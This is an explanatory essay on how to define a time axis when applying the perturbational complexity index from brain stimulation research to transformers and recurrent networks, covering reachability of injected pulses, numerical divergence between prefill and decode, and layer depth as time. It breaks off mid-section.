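# Defining the time course of an evoked response in a neural network

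## How the brain's response to a pulse is timed, and what a network offers instead of milliseconds

An evoked response is the difference a brief disturbance makes to a system's later activity, compared with the same system left alone. In neuroscience, the system is usually a brain, the disturbance a flash, a click or a magnetic pulse, and the later activity a pattern of voltages at the scalp. One measure of an evoked response, the perturbational complexity index (PCI), is used to test for consciousness in people who cannot speak or move. An experimenter delivers a magnetic pulse to the cortex, records the electrical response for about 300 milliseconds and computes how hard that response is to compress. Responses are harder to compress in people who are awake than in people who are in deep sleep or under any of several anaesthetics.

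The test needs no speech, movement or cooperation, so researchers may want to try it on systems other than brains, including artificial neural networks. Most of the procedure transfers easily. A researcher can deliver a pulse by adding numbers to a network's internal activity at one place, then read every other number inside the network without electrodes. Milliseconds are harder to transfer, because a language model computes layer by layer, processes text word by word, and runs on a chip that takes real time to do both. Layers, words and clock time each put the network's states in a different order. A protocol has to choose one of these orderings as its time axis, and that choice largely determines what the measurement can find.

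### From pulse to number

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) sends a brief surge of current through a coil resting on the scalp. The surge creates a changing magnetic field, which induces an electric field in the cortex underneath and makes neurons there fire. In *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness*, Bai, Xia and colleagues (2016) stimulated a brain-injured patient with pulses that took about 100 microseconds to rise and about 800 to reach zero. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the voltages that follow.

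Two brain regions can show matching spontaneous activity because one drives the other or because a third region drives both, and these cases are hard to tell apart from a passive recording. A pulse delivered at a known place and time avoids this problem, since whatever reliably follows it is an effect of it. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* adds that similar-looking activity can occur with and without consciousness, and that only a perturbation reveals which other states the brain can reach from it.

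In *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, Casali (2013) turned this idea into a number. The experimenter first repeats the pulse at the same spot, typically around 200 times. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) carried out the procedure on 24 patients in Moscow, leaving a random gap of 2 to 2.3 seconds between pulses. At that rate, 200 pulses take about seven minutes. The experimenter then averages the trials, with the pulse as time zero in each, which cancels most of the brain activity unrelated to the pulse.

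Scalp electrodes pick up a blurred mixture of signals from many regions, so the next step, source modelling, estimates the current at many places in the cortex. A statistical test then compares the current at each of these sources, at each moment, with the activity before the pulse. The results form a binary matrix with one row per source and one column per time sample, containing a 1 wherever the current exceeds what chance fluctuation would produce and a 0 everywhere else. Sinitsyn and colleagues kept 362.5 samples per second and used those from 8 to 300 milliseconds after the pulse, which gives about 106 columns spaced 2.76 milliseconds apart.

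Lempel-Ziv compression measures the variety in the matrix. The algorithm treats the matrix as one string of L zeros and ones and cuts it into pieces, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. The last piece may be a repeat because the string runs out. The number of pieces is the complexity, c. For example, 0101010101010101 and 0110001011101001 each have sixteen digits, eight of them ones. The first string splits into three pieces: a 0, a 1, and one long copy of what came before. The second splits into seven.

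A matrix with very few ones has little room for variety, whatever the brain is doing. Casali therefore divides c by the value that a long random string with the same share of ones would have. If p is the share of ones, the source entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and the index is

PCI = c · log₂ L / (L · H).

The score of a maximally complex response approaches 1 as the string becomes very long. The irregular sixteen-digit string above would score 1.75, so the scale is meaningless for a tiny matrix. Very weak responses also need separate handling. Sinitsyn and colleagues set PCI to zero whenever the source entropy was 0.08 or less, because they could not then distinguish the few ones in the matrix from chance at the 1% level.

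### What 300 milliseconds of response look like

In Casali's first example, a single volunteer responded to the pulse while awake with a chain of activity in widely separate areas, which became active at different times, and PCI was 0.51. During non-rapid-eye-movement (NREM) sleep early in the night, the same pulse produced a short response that stayed near the coil. When Casali nearly doubled the strength of the pulse, the response covered much of the cortex, but as a single slow wave in which many regions switched on and stayed on together. PCI was 0.21 and 0.23 in the two sleep sessions. PCI can therefore be low because the response stays local or because it is widespread but uniform.

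The early part of the response is a poor guide to the brain's state. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (Destexhe, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which the initial local response was stronger in slow-wave sleep than in wakefulness. The sleep response died out quickly, while the waking response continued as a sequence of waves to nearby and distant areas. Casali also found that the difference appeared late when he computed PCI cumulatively over time. Just after the pulse, the index grew at a similar rate in every state, and most of the difference arose after 40 milliseconds. The waking and unconscious curves separated fastest between 50 and 150 milliseconds, and after about 100 milliseconds the waking curve kept climbing while the unconscious ones levelled off.

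Some timing choices keep artefacts out of the data. Bai and colleagues discarded the first 20 milliseconds because the pulse contaminates the electrodes, and Sinitsyn and colleagues delayed the recharging of their stimulator until a full second after the pulse to avoid a later artefact. The 300-millisecond limit suits healthy brains recorded at the scalp, but it suits other cases less well. Bai and colleagues saw activity between 250 and 400 milliseconds in their patient, where healthy volunteers showed none, and suspected abnormal transmission through damaged tissue. After twenty daily sessions of repetitive stimulation, most of the patient's response fell within 300 milliseconds, and her PCI had risen from 0.28 to 0.37. Even this single case shows that a response window, the period over which a protocol records, can cut off part of a response. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies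 consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, by Breyton, Fousek and colleagues, used a ten-second window in a computer simulation of the whole brain.

### The published ranges and the cut-off

Casali reported the following values for healthy volunteers and for patients who had come out of coma.

| Condition | People | PCI range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.55 |
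| NREM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.24 |
| Midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 | 0.28 |
| Propofol, deep | 6 | 0.13–0.30 | 0.23 |
| Xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.23 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 | 0.24 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.39 |
| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 | 0.43 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57 |

Patients with locked-in syndrome are fully aware but almost completely paralysed, so their high scores are the best single argument that PCI tracks something other than behaviour. Deep NREM sleep is typically dreamless, but Ping, Guan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* that dreaming is not confined to rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, so a sleeping person is not always unconscious. In the one volunteer whom Casali could record through every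 stage, PCI was 0.39 on falling asleep and 0.46 in REM sleep, from which the volunteer woke and reported a dream.

The gap between the highest vegetative score and the lowest minimally conscious one is only 0.01, with six patients in each group. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, set the boundary using 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. The best cut-off separated the conscious from the unconscious without error. Breyton and colleagues and Sinitsyn and colleagues both give its value as 0.31. Among patients who could not communicate, it classed 94.7% of 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious, along with 9 of 43 in a vegetative state. In the Moscow replication, 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 unresponsive ones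 scored above it. The vegetative and unresponsive patients above the cut-off may have hidden consciousness or may be false positives, and no independent evidence exists to decide which. Because the cut-off was derived from human cortex using particular recording and statistical methods, a network's score can't be compared with it.

### A second index that counts transitions

PCI in its original form requires at least 60 electrodes, source modelling and complex statistics, according to the expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*. In *A fast and general method to empirically estimate the complexity*, Comolatti, Pigorini and colleagues (2019) set out to remove these demands with an index they named PCI-ST, for "state transitions". They reasoned that a row of zeros and ones already describes a place switching between a baseline state and a response state, so the switches could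 simply be counted.

The calculation begins by replacing the electrodes with principal components, a small set of independent patterns that together account for at least 99% of the strength of the response. It drops any component that barely rises above the noise. For each of the rest it takes the signal at every moment, compares it with the signal at every other moment in the window, and marks the pair as near or far according to a threshold ε. A transition is a change from near to far, or back again, between one sample and the next. The pre-pulse baseline goes through the same treatment. The method then selects the threshold ε* at which the response most exceeds the baseline, and assigns component n the score

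ΔNST = T · [NST(response, ε*) − k · NST(baseline, ε*)],

where NST is the average number of transitions, T is the number of samples in the response and k is a weight on the baseline. PCI-ST is the sum of these scores over all components.

PCI-ST multiplies by T, the length of the response, whereas the original index divides by the length of the string. Comolatti and colleagues chose this factor so that sampling rate would hardly matter. Doubling the rate halves the transitions per sample but doubles T. The score also doubles if activity of the same character lasts twice as long, so a PCI-ST value means little without the length of its window. The indices also differ in how they treat repetition, since Lempel-Ziv compresses a steady oscillation to almost nothing, while PCI-ST counts new transitions in every cycle.

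This difference matters little in the brain, because evoked responses are short and irregular. Across 382 sessions with healthy volunteers, the two indices correlated at 0.82 and separated conscious from unconscious states about equally well. PCI-ST averaged 47.89 in wakefulness and 14.19 in NREM sleep or anaesthesia, so the 0.31 cut-off does not apply to it. Comolatti and colleagues also used PCI-ST on recordings from electrodes inside the brains of nine epilepsy patients, with electrical pulses instead of magnetic ones, and found waking responses with waves that lasted up to 600 milliseconds. An index that grows with the window is much less suitable for a network whose activity settles into a loop, because the loop continues for as long as the researcher records.

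### Five things that time supplies

Both indices reduce a matrix to a number, whether or not its columns are moments in time. Interpreting that number as a measure of an evoked response depends on properties of physical time that the recording has automatically, and five of them matter most.

The most basic property of time in a brain recording is causal order. Activity at 200 milliseconds can depend on activity at 100 milliseconds, but not the reverse. An analyst can therefore treat the recording before the pulse as a sample of the undisturbed brain. Causal order also means that any effect of the pulse at 200 milliseconds must have passed through the brain's state at 100 milliseconds.

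Each channel also keeps its identity across samples. The source in row 17 is the same patch of cortex in every column, so a run of ones along that row means that patch stayed active. If someone relabelled the sources between samples, Lempel-Ziv would still count pieces, but the count would partly reflect the relabelling, and it would be meaningless to say that the response moved from one place to another.

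Equal intervals matter for any measure that involves a rate. Casali calculated how fast waking and unconscious responses diverge in 25-millisecond steps, and found that they diverge fastest between 50 and 150 milliseconds. If some steps had lasted 5 milliseconds and others 80, the unequal steps could have produced that peak. PCI-ST's insensitivity to sampling rate also depends on evenly spaced samples.

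A fourth property is that the same physical law applies at every step, which is easy to overlook because it is always true of a brain. Synapses weaken and ion channels close during a response, but these changes are part of the brain's state and follow the same biophysics at 250 milliseconds as at 50. In the simulation by Breyton and colleagues, each of the 84 regions follows one set of equations before, during and after the stimulus, and the pulse enters only as a brief extra current. If the rule changed from step to step, a response might vary because of those changes and tell us little about how the parts interact. Mathematicians call dynamics autonomous when the same rule applies at every step and nothing comes in from outside. A patient's brain in a TMS session meets the second condition only approximately. For instance, the coil clicks, and the click would evoke a response of its own,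 so experimenters play masking noise through earphones.

Finally, activity in the brain can return to where it started. Region A excites region B, B excites A, and A now responds from a different state. Casali relates the divergence at around 100 milliseconds to the time cortical networks need to build up interactions through feed-forward connections and re-entrant ones, which lead back. Destexhe and colleagues describe a small-scale version in slices of living cortex. When the slice was in a sleep-like rhythm, an electrical pulse produced a large synchronised response that soon collapsed. After researchers added the chemicals that promote arousal in an intact brain, the response reverberated through the slice and became more complex. Excitability alone did not explain the change, because a drug that raised excitability in a different way barely changed complexity.

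A time axis for a network can pass or fail on each of these separately.

### Transformers: a grid with two directions

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token position a vector, often of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. Every layer adds its output to what is already there, so each position carries a running sum up through the stack, which researchers call the residual stream. Write x(l, p) for the vector at position p as it enters layer l. Then

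x(l + 1, p) = x(l, p) + F_l(x(l, 1), …, x(l, p)).

The function F_l combines attention, which lets each position use information from itself and earlier positions, with a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. F has the subscript l because each layer normally has its own learned weights, so the rule at layer 10 differs from the rule at layer 11.

The states of a transformer form a grid, with layers running one way and token positions the other. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from input to output. A pulse is a vector that the researcher adds at one cell of the grid, and the evoked response is the difference between the pulsed grid and an unpulsed one. This response is easier to measure than the brain's because a researcher can run the same text with and without the pulse. If nothing random enters the computation, the 200 repetitions and the pre-pulse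 baseline are unnecessary. However, neither direction of the grid is inherently time, and a pulse at a given cell can affect only some of the others.

During prefill, a language model processes all the positions of a given text in parallel. During decode, it produces new tokens one at a time, and each new token becomes input for the next step. To follow a pulse across positions, a researcher can keep the text the same in both runs (fixed-text replay) or let each run generate its own text (free generation). In free generation, the pulse can change a token, which then becomes part of the input for later steps.

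### Recurrent and state-space networks

A recurrent network keeps a state h and updates it with each new input u:

h(t) = f(h(t − 1), u(t)).

A recurrent network updates the same units at every step, using the same function f and the same weights, so activity can circulate among them for as long as the updating continues. On paper this is the closest match to the brain. Recurrent networks were the standard design for language before transformers replaced them. In ordinary use a new input u arrives at every step, so the dynamics are autonomous only if the researcher withholds it. A step is one application of f, however long that takes, and has no duration of its own.

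State-space networks also carry a state forward, but the update is linear in that state:

h(t) = A(t) h(t − 1) + B(t) u(t), with output y(t) = C(t) h(t).

The design comes from control theory, where the same equations describe a physical system in continuous time. Many versions keep a step-size parameter that converts the continuous equation into discrete steps. A, B and C are constant in the earlier models, but selective models such as the widely used Mamba compute some of them from each input, so the update rule depends on the text. Linearity also lets a chip calculate many steps in parallel, so the hardware need not follow the order of steps in the equation. A full model stacks many such layers, with non-linear operations between them, so it has depth as well as a sequence of steps.

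### The candidate axes

Five orderings could reasonably replace milliseconds. Layer depth follows a single forward pass from input to output. Token position follows the text, whether a fixed text is replayed or the network generates freely. Recurrent steps count applications of f, and state-space steps count updates of the linear state. In a language model both usually advance with the tokens, though a recurrent network can also keep updating without a new token. The fifth is wall-clock time, measured in seconds or hardware cycles. It uses the same unit as brain recordings, but a faster chip shortens every interval while carrying out the same computation.

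## Working out what a pulse can reach before choosing a time axis

A pulse can change only what the network computes from the pulsed vector. The network's wiring sets this limit, whichever of the five time axes a researcher prefers, so a protocol should begin by working it out with a dependency graph. Each node in the graph is a vector that the network computes, and an arrow runs from node A to node B if the network uses A to calculate B. Following the arrows forward from the pulsed node gives the reachable set, which contains every node the pulse could influence.

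### The rule for a fixed text

In a transformer, the nodes are the cells of a layer-by-position grid, where cell (l, p) holds the vector that layer l outputs at position p. Most language models are decoder-only and use a causal mask, which prevents each position from using later ones. In these models, every arrow goes from one layer to the next and either stays at the same position or moves to a later one.

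Now add a pulse after layer a at position p. Layers 1 to a have already done their work without it. At layer a + 1, position p receives the pulsed vector through the residual stream, and every later position can receive it through attention. Positions before p can't, and since they have only unpulsed inputs at this layer, the same is true at the next layer and all the way up. So the pulse can affect cell (l, q) exactly when

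l > a and q ≥ p.

With L layers and n positions, that makes (L − a)(n − p + 1) cells.

A model with 12 layers and a text of 50 tokens give a grid of 600 cells. A pulse after layer 4 at position 10 can reach layers 5 to 12 at positions 10 to 50, which is 8 × 41 = 328 cells. The other 272 cannot respond. Of these, 72 are in layers 5 to 12 at positions 1 to 9, and 200 are in layers 1 to 4. The 200 include the pulsed cell, which the researcher changed directly.

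*Hasse Diagrams for Attention* (Li and Guo, 2026) gives a method for finding which positions a pulse can reach under any mask. It uses a square table A with a row and a column for each position, where the entry in row i, column j is 1 if one layer can carry information from position i to position j, and 0 otherwise. The k-th power of A, with every positive entry replaced by 1, shows which positions k layers can connect. Under a causal mask, the first layer makes every possible connection. If each position can attend only to itself and the three positions before it, the response spreads by at most three positions per layer, and the number of reachable cells falls from 328 to 116. In a model such as BERT, which attends in both directions, the pulse can reach all 8 × 50 = 400 cells, including those at earlier words, because only the mask gives token position a causal direction.

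The rule does not depend on training. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* with three randomly initialised networks. They added a vector eight times the typical length to one of nine sentences at layer 6, then trained a simple classifier to identify the altered sentence from layer 24 at a later position. The classifier was right 31.5% of the time just after the sentences and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens further on, compared with about 11% for guessing. So a pulse travelling a long way is not evidence that the network has learned to transmit it. The rule also does not guarantee a measurable effect in any particular cell, because attention may give the pulsed position almost no weight.

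### When the model writes its own text

Free generation adds an arrow to the graph from the top layer at one position to layer 1 at the next, through the token that the top layer produces. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) point out in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* that this is the only route from a deep layer to a shallower one in a standard transformer.

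Suppose the model generates from position 10 on, so that its output there becomes token 11. The pulse can then also reach layers 1 to 4 at the 40 later positions, which adds 160 cells for a total of 488. If the first 30 tokens are instead a prompt, token 31 is the earliest that can change, and the total is 408.

Layers 1 to 4 match the unpulsed run until the model emits a different token. If that first happens at position 23, these layers are identical through position 22 and can differ from 23 onwards. The token also passes little information back to them. Tirosh and colleagues calculate that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the vector it came from has hundreds or thousands of numbers. If the model samples its tokens at random, both runs need the same random numbers, or the texts will diverge even without a pulse.

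Some designs pass more than the chosen token from higher layers back to lower ones. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) describes a transformer whose lowest layer can use the highest-level representations of earlier positions. In that model, our example pulse would reach the same 488 cells on a fixed text, without any token changing. LIFT, by Tirosh and colleagues, feeds its probabilities for up to 1,024 candidate tokens back to the input along with the chosen token. Knowing that a model is a transformer is therefore not enough to determine its graph.

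### Why prefill and decode give the same activations

Decode takes one position through all 12 layers before it starts on the next. Prefill takes all 50 positions through layer 1, then all 50 through layer 2, and so on. The blog post *information flow in transformers* explains that these are two ways of running the same program. For example, layer 7 at position 20 needs the output of layer 6 at positions 1 to 20. Both schedules have those 20 vectors ready in time and apply the same weights to them, so they get the same answer and don't need separate graphs.

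During decode, the model stores each position's keys and values, the vectors that later positions use to attend to it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the keys and values of past tokens never change, so the model can cache them. This follows from the reachability rule that no later position can alter an earlier one. A speculative forum post, *Notes on Transformer Consciousness*, goes further and infers that prefill and decode would produce the same experience. The equivalence of prefill and decode activations depends on the standard graph. LIFT can prefill a prompt in parallel only by substituting a learned placeholder for the fed-back probabilities, so its prefill and decode activations differ.

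Even in a standard transformer, the match is exact only in theory. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, which comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran three open models on school mathematics problems with and without the cache. In 16-bit arithmetic the text from the two versions always diverged, and in a 32-bit control the differences in text disappeared.

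*Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (Lorup, 2026) compared prefill with processing tokens one at a time, using 200 fixed texts and a 14-billion-parameter model derived from Qwen2.5. The two caches differed by a median of 1.2% in 16-bit arithmetic and 0.0004% in 32-bit arithmetic. The model's next token was the same in all 200 cases at either precision. But 166 of the 200 continuations later diverged in 16-bit arithmetic, typically after about 88 tokens, while none did in 32-bit. Lorup also swapped the caches between runs, and every divergent continuation tested followed the cache it had received. These results come from one family of models on one type of chip, so the percentages may not carry over to others.

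A researcher who pulses a model during decode but takes the baseline from prefill may find a difference of about 1% that has nothing to do with the pulse. In free generation, that difference can grow until the model produces a different text. Both runs should therefore use the same mode, precision and batch size. Thinking Machines found that batch size, the number of texts a chip processes together, can also change the rounding.

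### A partial order is not yet a time axis

The cell at layer 7, position 12 and the cell at layer 6, position 20 cannot affect each other, so the dependency graph does not order them. Prefill computes the layer 6 cell first, while decode computes the layer 7 cell first. The graph provides only a partial order, meaning that it leaves some pairs unranked.

*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) dealt with the same problem in networks of computers. Lamport borrowed the idea from special relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two events happened first but must agree on which events could have caused which others. Timestamps can put all the events in a single sequence that respects this causal order, but many other sequences respect it equally well.

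A time axis for a transformer assigns a timestamp t to every cell. *Wavefront Parallelization for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) checks timestamps on a grid using another result of Lamport's, by which a schedule is valid if and only if every dependency moves forward in time. Let t = αl + βp, where l is the cell's layer, p is its position, and α and β are constants. On a fixed text, each dependency goes up one layer and forward d positions, with d at least 0, so t increases by α + βd. This increase is always positive if α is positive and β is not negative.

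In free generation, the extra arrow runs from layer 12 at one position to layer 1 at the next, which changes t by β − 11α. For time to move forward, β must now be more than 11 times α, which rules out layer depth as a timestamp. The table applies four timestamps to the example pulse, using the step and cell counts from the fixed-text case.

| Timestamp | Steps with a possible response | Reachable cells per step | Fixed text | Free generation |
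|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer, t = l | 8 | 41 | Valid | Sometimes runs backwards |
| Position, t = p | 41 | 8 | Ties within each position | Ties within each position |
| Diagonal, t = l + p | 48 | 1, rising to 8, then falling to 1 | Valid | Sometimes runs backwards |
| Decode order, t = l + 12p | 328 | 1 | Valid | Valid |

If position is the time axis, a pulse's effects never move backwards in time. However, all 12 layers at a position share the same timestamp, even though the lower layers affect the higher ones.

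The same 328 numbers give very different time courses under these timestamps. If we count time by layer, the response can cover every later position in a single step. If we count by position, it takes 41 steps to cover them. If we count along the diagonals, the response seems to build up over eight steps even if every reachable cell responds equally, because the diagonals get longer. None of these descriptions is wrong, but a researcher who reports that a response "spread quickly" or "built up gradually" may be describing an effect of the chosen timestamp.

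Engineers already change the order in which a network's computations run. *Diagonal Batching Unlocks Parallelism in Recurrent Memory Transformers for Long Contexts* (Sivtsov, Rodkin and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers modified to divide a text into segments and pass a memory from each segment to the next. With 12 layers and 50 segments, computing one layer of one segment at a time takes 600 steps, while computing along diagonals takes 61. On a text of 131,072 tokens, the diagonal schedule made a one-billion-parameter model 1.8 times faster without retraining. The order in which a chip does the work is therefore a poor guide to which timestamp is right.

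### Graphs in which activity can return

In the dependency graph of a recurrent network, a unit at step 11 is a different node from the same unit at step 10. Every arrow runs from one step to the next, so the graph has no loops even though the wiring diagram does. The step count is therefore a valid timestamp, and a pulse to a unit can affect that unit's own later state.

In a transformer reading a fixed text, a pulse added after layer 4 never affects layer 4 at any position. If the example had 12 recurrent layers instead, a pulse to the state of layer 4 at position 10 could also affect layer 4 at the 40 later positions, increasing the reachable set from 328 cells to 368.

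*Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026) contrasts attention, which carries influence from one position to another in a single hop, with state-space layers, which pass it through every step in between. Getting from position 10 to position 50 takes one hop in an attention layer and 40 in a state-space layer. If the whole state of a recurrent or state-space network shows no difference at step 30, the response is over. In a transformer, position 50 can attend directly to position 10, so it can respond even if no layer shows a difference at position 30. A run of positions with no difference is therefore a bad reason to stop recording a transformer.

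### Zeros that the wiring guarantees

If a researcher pulses the example model after layer 4 and records layers 1 to 4 on a fixed text, they will find no response. Any decoder-only transformer would give this result, even one with random weights, so it isn't evidence that early layers are robust to disturbance. Any such model would also show no response at words before the pulse. The same limit applies to lesions. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) describes damage to the top four of GPT-2-medium's 24 layers, which could alter the layers below only through the generated text.

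For comparing pulse sites, the share of reachable cells that respond is a fairer measure than the number that respond, because some sites can reach many more cells than others. In the example model, a pulse after layer 10 at position 40 can reach only 2 × 11 = 22 cells. It will almost certainly produce a smaller response than a pulse that can reach 328 cells, so the smaller response is not evidence that the late layers are less excitable.

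The guaranteed zeros from unreachable cells also distort a complexity index. Suppose each cell contributes a single 1 or 0, and a random half of the 328 reachable cells respond. Among the reachable cells, the share of ones is 50% and the source entropy is 1. Across all 600 cells, the share drops to 27% and the entropy to 0.85. In a very large grid with these proportions, including the unreachable cells would lower PCI from 1 to about 0.65, even though the response would be the same.

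Unreachable cells are useful as a control. If both runs use the same fixed text, mode, precision and batch size, the values in these cells should differ by exactly zero. Any other difference means that the researcher has drawn the graph wrongly or that something besides the pulse has changed between the runs. Rubin and colleagues, for example, found that some of their reruns failed to reproduce saved activations within the tolerance they had set, and that the results depended on the attention implementation.

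## Using layer depth as time

Layer number is a valid timestamp on a fixed text, and using it takes only one forward pass with the pulse and one without.

### Setting up the measurement

The researcher pulses the residual stream after layer a at position p and runs a matched copy of the model without the pulse. After each later layer l, the researcher subtracts the unpulsed vector from the pulsed one at every position q:

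δ(l, q) = x_pulsed(l, q) − x_unpulsed(l, q).

The response matrix has one column for each layer from a + 1 to the last, and its rows are the coordinates of the residual stream at each position.

A layer adds to the stream twice, first through attention and then through its feed-forward network, so a researcher can also record between the two. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) does this with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and gets 64 recordings from each pass. Half-layer recordings show which part of a layer changed the difference, but they don't make the response last longer. The half-steps are also unequal, because attention changed the stream less than the feed-forward networks did in this model.

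Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the last token of each text. That is enough to describe an undisturbed pass, but a pulse at an earlier token can reach the last one only through attention. A recording of the last token alone could therefore show nothing for several layers, then a response without showing where it came from. The recording should cover every position from p onwards.

### How closely depth resembles time

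Layers have a causal order, as moments in time do. If the recording covers every position, any effect that a pulse at an early layer has on layer 20 must have passed through the recorded state at layer 10.

Channels only partly keep their identity across layers. Every layer adds to the same 4,096 coordinates, and Fernando and Guitchounts found that most coordinates correlated strongly from one recording to the next, typically above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. But the direction that represents a given concept changes with depth. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares these directions across layers in four models using cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between a concept's directions was about 0.5 for layers two apart and close to the level of random vectors for layers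 eight apart. Row 17 of the matrix is therefore the same coordinate throughout, but it may help represent largely unrelated things at layers 5 and 25.

Layers also differ in how much they change the hidden state. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), the first and last layers turned the hidden state by nearly 90 degrees, while the layers between turned it much less. A response may therefore change fastest at layer 1 only because layer 1 changes everything a lot. Plotting the change in the unpulsed state alongside the change in the response would help check for this. Layer numbers are hard to compare across models too, because layer 24 is 86% of the way through a 28-layer model and 71% of the way through a 34-layer one.

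Depth fails the remaining two tests in an ordinary transformer. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls a token's path through the layers a "vertical" trajectory and classes it as non-autonomous, because each layer has its own weights. A response may therefore change simply because layer 11 computes something different from layer 10, and a complexity index can't separate that from interaction between the parts. Activity also can't return to a layer that has already run, except in models that reuse layers, which are better treated as recurrent.

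### The window ends where the network does

When layer depth is used as time, the architecture limits how long a response can be measured. In a 32-layer network, a pulse after layer 20 can be followed for only 12 steps, even if the response would have continued through more layers. If the difference is still large at the last layer, the researcher knows only that the response lasted at least 12 steps, and statisticians would call this measurement censored.

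Pulse sites are hard to compare because a later pulse has fewer layers left to pass through. In a 32-layer network, a pulse after layer 2 has 30 steps ahead of it, while a pulse after layer 20 has 12. Cutting the earlier pulse's response to 12 steps makes the windows equal in length, but one then covers layers 3 to 14 and the other covers layers 21 to 32. Comparing both responses at layers 21 to 32 matches the layers, but the earlier pulse's response is already 18 steps old when the comparison begins. No window matches both the age of the response and the layers it passes through. Brain experiments don't have this problem, because the same cortex is there at every moment after the pulse.

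The cut-off can also be mistaken for a finding about stability. Fernando and Guitchounts moved the residual stream of one short sentence to various points in a two-dimensional summary of its usual states, then tested whether it returned. States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 returned closer to their undisturbed path than states displaced at layer 0 or layer 31. The result for layer 0 may reflect a property of the early network. But the failure to return after displacement at layer 31 is not evidence that late layers are unstable, because almost no layers remained in which the state could return.

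### Following a pulse through Llama 3.1 8B

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can identify which part of its own activity a researcher has altered. They used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, whose layers they number from 0 to 31. For each of several concepts, such as "dust" or "betrayal", they subtracted the model's average activity on contrasting text from its average activity on text about the concept. They scaled the resulting vector to a set strength and added it at every token of one sentence among several.

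The pulse was followed through the layers by injecting it at layer 2, with strength 6, into one of five sentences. Each attention head, a unit within a layer that sets how much weight one position gives to another, was then scored on whether the injected sentence had gained the most attention from the final token. All 32 heads at layer 3 were correct every time. Accuracy was between 67% and 97% at layers 4 to 8 and averaged 37% in layers 20 to 31, where guessing would give 20%. Heads at layers 0 to 2 scored 13%, but they ran before the pulse was injected, so that figure shows only how far the score can stray from 20% with no signal.

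Hahami and colleagues also tracked when the model's answer formed. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the intermediate state at each layer, and checked whether the result favoured the number of the right sentence. It did so 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, where accuracy levelled off.

The rise from 28% to 72% over 16 layers is better evidence that the network was converting information into a form the output step can decode than that the response was building up. The heads at layer 3 had already located the sentence perfectly. The logit lens measures how well the final output step can decode an intermediate state, and representations rotate with depth, so a low score at layer 4 may mean that the information was present in a different form.

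A readout from the output also needs a control. When Hahami and colleagues asked the model whether it had detected an injection, a strong pulse at layer 0 seemed to produce 97% accuracy. But the same pulse shifted the model towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount when they asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so it had made the model more inclined to say yes to anything. Asking the model to choose among several sentences avoids this problem, because a general shift towards "yes" does not favour any one of them.

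In a version with ten sentences, the model named the right sentence up to 88% of the time when the injection was at layer 2, and up to 65% when it was at layer 4. For injections at layer 11 and beyond, it did no better than guessing. Hahami and colleagues suggest that late injections leave too few layers to turn the signal into an answer, and that the network damps the signal before it can influence the output.

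A shortage of remaining layers can't fully explain why late pulses fail. In the five-sentence test, the pulse at layer 2 had reached 60% accuracy after ten layers, while a pulse at layer 11 still fails with 20 layers ahead of it. Which layers remain may matter more. Hahami and colleagues place the critical stage of detection in layers 3 to 8, which a later pulse misses. The late pulses were also weaker relative to the residual stream. In *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) found that the residual vectors in a 40-layer Qwen model grew in length by about 32% per layer up to layer 9 and 8% per layer after that, or roughly a hundredfold by layer 38. The stream grows with depth in Llama too, so a pulse of fixed length is a smaller disturbance at layer 20 than at layer 2. Scaling the pulse to the length of the local stream would remove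 that difference, but not the difference in which layers remain.

### Why a response can grow and fade at once

Hahami and colleagues recorded two signs that the stream recovers after a pulse. The cosine similarity between the pulsed and unpulsed states rose back towards 1, and the projection of their difference onto the injected direction decayed roughly exponentially. The projection measures how much of the difference still points in the direction of the pulse.

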